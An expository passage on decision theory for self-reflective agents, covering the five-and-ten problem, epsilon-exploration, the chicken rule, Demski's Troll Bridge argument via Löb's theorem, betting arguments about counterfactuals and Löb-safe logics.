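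Suppose the left path is worth 5 to an agent and the right path is worth 10. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that a cosmic ray sends it right and also does 1,000 worth of damage. How V ranks the paths depends on how often the agent goes right for other reasons:

| Chance of going right without a cosmic ray | V(left) | V(right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −990 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 9.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 10.0 |

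In the top row, going right has a lift of about −1,000, and going left has a lift of about a millionth. Like Cheryl's, these lifts average to zero when weighted by the act credences, but they differ greatly in size. If the agent always goes left because of this calculation, going right is such bad news only because of that habit.

### Acting at random

The table suggests fixing the problem by making the agent take every action occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of acting at random. Exploration keeps V defined and lets an agent that faces similar decisions often enough learn from experience what each action leads to.

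The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it can, it may treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. One way to prevent this is to have the agent switch to a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Exploration can still give an agent the wrong answer when people respond to what kind of agent it is. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Stealing at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't predict the theft or doesn't think a single anomaly deserves punishment. But the interviewer wouldn't hire the agent if stealing were its normal policy.

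A random act, like firing a chief executive at random, carries no information about the reasons that usually lead to such an act. It can therefore help an agent estimate U, but not learn what its deliberate choices are evidence of.

### Taking any action proved impossible

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different fix for programs that search for proofs. Before comparing its options, the program looks for a proof that it won't take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this the chicken rule, because the program is "playing chicken" with the universe.

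In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the program takes $5 would also prove that it doesn't take $10. The program would then take $10, making the proof's conclusion false. As long as everything provable in PA is true, no such proof exists, so the program can't reject $10 on the grounds that it won't take it.

Benson-Tilsen studies programs that know the order of their search and can tell whether any given statement is provable. He shows that the only search order that guarantees the best result for all of them is to check the highest possible payoff for every action before checking any lower payoff. This order works like the chicken rule, because if such a program could prove that it wouldn't take an action, it could also prove that the action had the highest payoff. It would then take the action, contradicting its own proof.

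He doesn't find the solution fully satisfying, because the program deliberately limits its knowledge of itself. A program that can edit its own code might not keep the rule. The rule is also harder to apply to probabilities, where it may only ensure that every action has an infinitesimal probability.

Soares and Fallenstein add that the rule protects only a program that follows it. Suppose we use the same proof search to evaluate a simpler program that always outputs "Low", although "Medium" and "High" would give higher payoffs. We can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", so we can also prove that if it did, it would get the highest payoff. The search may then identify "Medium" as the best choice, even though "High" is better.

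### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule also creates a new problem, which Demski presented in a 2019 post called *Troll Bridge*. The post credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent:

| | Reasoning is consistent | Reasoning is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Doesn't cross | 0 | 0 |

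The agent reasons in PA and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Mathematicians have good reason to think PA is consistent, so crossing should be safe. Yet the agent can prove the statement C, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose C is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does this only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. There are then proofs in PA that crossing pays −10 and that it pays something else. Together they imply that the agent doesn't cross. But we can also prove that it does, by running its code. So PA is inconsistent.
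4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent finds this proof. It can also prove that staying put pays 0, so it stays put.

By Gödel's theorem, a consistent agent can't prove that its own reasoning is consistent, so this agent could never have proved that crossing was safe. Its decision not to cross is therefore unsurprising, but it is strange that the agent becomes certain of disaster when it should only be unsure.

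### When the agent can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk. In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and takes the action with the highest V, or stays put if there is a tie. It also follows a version of the chicken rule, under which it takes any action it gives probability 0. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

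Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then V is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule. In that case the troll destroys the bridge, and crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove, without that assumption, that crossing yields −10.

If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is defective, its options look like this:

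| | U | V | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 9.8 | −10 | −19.8 |
| Stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crossing is conclusive evidence that the agent is defective, but staying put scores 0 whether or not it is defective, so the evidence counts only against crossing. The agent is certain that crossing would lead to the disaster, so it would refuse to cross even if the disaster lost it only a millionth of a point.

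*Troll Bridge* compares the problem to the smoking gene, since a hidden defect leads to both the act and the harm. The payoffs are closer to those of the psychopath button, because a defective agent comes to no harm if it stays put, while someone with the gene is at risk even if she abstains. The smoker and Paul get the correlation from statistics or background beliefs about people like them, whereas this agent derives it from its own rule for choosing.

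Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. If crossing provably yields −10 points, the agent crosses only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the proof works as before. The post considers an agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The agent may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, then discover the proof and never choose to cross again.

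### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

One commenter on the post restates the first version of the argument in a way that sounds reasonable. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent agent can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross.

Demski replies with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would let her checkmate her opponent in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she decides against it. Demski later grants that a strange-looking move can be a good reason to expect more mistakes. The reasoning is circular only if the expected mistakes are the sole reason the move looks bad. That seems to be the case for the probabilistic agent, which had no reason to think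 that crossing was foolish before it found the proof.

Another commenter suggests that the inference is correct for an onlooker but not for the agent. Someone who knew the code and saw the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its reasoning was inconsistent. While deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. This is the causalist's position on Newcomb's problem, and it is more persuasive here, because an agent that ignored the evidence and crossed would gain 10 points.

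### Betting against separate counterfactuals

An agent could avoid the problem by evaluating its options with counterfactual expectations that it doesn't calculate from conditional probabilities. It could use U or any other account of what would happen if it acted differently. In a 2021 post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones.

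Suppose an agent gives an action a counterfactual value of 8 and a conditional value of 4, and gives itself a 0.5 chance of taking it. A bookmaker sells the agent a contract that applies only if the agent takes the action, in which case the contract pays 8 minus whatever the action earns.

1. Before the decision, the agent uses its ordinary probabilities. The contract is worth 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2, so it gladly pays 1.
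2. At the moment of choice, it uses counterfactual values. If it takes the action, it expects the contract to pay 8 − 8 = 0. If it does anything else, the contract is void. So when the bookmaker offers 0.5 for the contract, it sells.

The agent has lost 0.5 whatever it does, and it learned nothing in between that could justify selling. If the conditional value is higher, the bookmaker reverses the contract.

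The argument assumes that buying the contract doesn't change what the agent will do. The diner's bets on wine did change her order, but a bookmaker can largely avoid this by keeping the stakes small. An agent can also escape the argument if it takes the action only when exploring at random and can't sell the contract in those rounds.

A more serious limit is that the action must have a nonzero probability. A causalist who is certain that she will take both of Newcomb's boxes has the same U and V for that option, and nobody can profit from her disagreement with EDT about taking only one. The agent's maximum price for the contract also falls as the action becomes less probable. In the cosmic-ray example, the two values of going right differ by about 1,000, but the contract is worth only about a millionth. The bets therefore give an agent almost no reason to adopt conditional expectations in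 the cases where those expectations are most misleading.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related case against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one scenario, an agent who follows CDT loses money on average by making a single choice. In another, she is certain to lose money over a series of choices.

A predictor who punishes whichever option the agent chooses can cause a loss of the first kind. Suppose a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy, and he is right 75% of the time. He never predicts that she will buy both, so her probabilities of finding money in the two boxes add up to at least 1. At least one box is therefore at least 50% likely to contain $3, so buying it has a U of at least $0.50. But buyers find money only 25% of the time, so buying a box has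 a V of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Changing her act credences during deliberation doesn't help, because buying at least one of the boxes always has a positive U.

### Expectations that agree without being the same

Demski thinks an agent that uses conditional expectations fails at Troll Bridge, and one that uses separate expectations loses bets. He proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation that actually arises, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other.

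Suppose again that it is provable that crossing pays −10. An agent that relies on conditional expectations has to value crossing at −10, but an agent with separate counterfactuals could still value it at 10 and cross because crossing looks best. The troll doesn't punish an agent that crosses for that reason, so the bridge survives. The step from "it is provable that crossing pays −10" to "crossing pays −10" then fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof that crossing pays −10, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations then agree, so the bookmaker can't exploit a difference between them.

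A troll could respond by punishing anyone whose reasons for crossing differ from EDT's. Demski considers this version uninteresting because an EDT agent doesn't cross, so nobody could ever cross safely. In the original problem, it seems that the agent could cross safely.

The proposal is incomplete because Demski hasn't worked out how to form the counterfactuals. A weak requirement is that the counterfactual for the action taken must match what happens. He uses a repeated version of Newcomb's problem to show that this isn't enough. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose an agent believes that its choice doesn't affect the contents. If it takes one box as an experiment and gets $10, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11. If it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that taking one would have paid nothing, and no experience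 can contradict these beliefs.

Demski considers this a failure to learn and wants extra constraints that make the counterfactuals match conditional expectations. A causalist would say the agent's beliefs are correct, so the constraints can't be neutral between EDT and CDT. The case for them depends largely on the betting argument.

Demski also considers an agent that doesn't fully accept everything it can prove. This could block the Löbian argument, but he finds it unprincipled because making the agent's beliefs more accurate would then make its decisions worse.

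### Changing the logic

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules for reasoning about one's own knowledge and beliefs. If □P now means "the agent believes P", Löb's theorem follows from three conditions, provided that the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs:

- If the agent believes P and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q.
- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P.
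- It believes everything that is provable in the logic.

Many standard models of knowledge and belief satisfy these conditions, and the paper shows that they become inconsistent when applied to such agents. It offers two alternative logics in which Löb's theorem can't be derived.

This could help an agent whose beliefs follow one of the new logics. It doesn't help the program in the five-and-ten problem, because provability in PA satisfies all three conditions. Avoiding Löb's theorem also doesn't give an agent a way to work out what would happen if it took an action its code rules out.

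The Löbian arguments don't obviously apply to the agent that Meulemans and colleagues described, because it learns about its own actions from experience instead of looking for proofs about its code. But it might still have almost no experience of an action it rarely takes, and most of that experience could come from times when something had gone wrong.
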